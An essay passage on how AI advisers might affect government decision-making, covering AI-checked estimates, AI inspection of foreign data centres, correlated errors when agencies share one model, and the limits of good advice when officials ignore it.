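Governments may soon take much more advice from AI systems, which could make the rational-actor model predict their behavior better. An AI adviser could check the arithmetic in a cost estimate, list options that no agency had proposed, and argue against a plan when officials might stay quiet to protect their careers. In Friedman's survey, a two-minute explanation of overconfidence slightly improved officials' estimates, and an AI could give a similar reminder every time an official wrote down a probability.

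AI could also help governments see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a foreign data centre's code and report only whether it was breaking an agreement, without revealing secrets. In the false-alarm example, a reliable inspection would raise the chance that an alarm was correct from 30% to 77%. But AI Frontiers points out that the tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late. A state could also use AI to produce convincing disinformation that made its own programme look slower than it was.

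People who rely on the same source can all make the same mistake, as people at RAND did when they shared a belief in the missile gap. Suppose three agencies each have a 20% chance of misjudging a rival's project, and the government follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three instead rely on one AI model that is wrong 10% of the time, each agency's error rate halves, but the government is still wrong about as often, and no agency will object when the model is wrong.

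Mazarr doubts that even very intelligent AI would straightforwardly improve strategic decisions, because causes interact in too many ways. Governments can also ignore good advice. The United States kept bombing North Vietnam after JASON found that the bombing was not working. An AI might have reached the same conclusion faster, but someone would still have had to act on it. Good advice also would not prevent a disaster caused by the situation rather than by bad reasoning, such as a war that results from a commitment problem.

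AI advice therefore seems most likely to help governments gather evidence and compare alternatives. It should help less with choosing an aim or giving up a project that powerful people want. A forecaster might give rationality more weight in routine technical decisions, but not in a decision about whether to attack another country's data centres. Governments could test this cheaply by having some analysts make forecasts with an AI's help and others make the same forecasts without it, then publishing how often each group was right.
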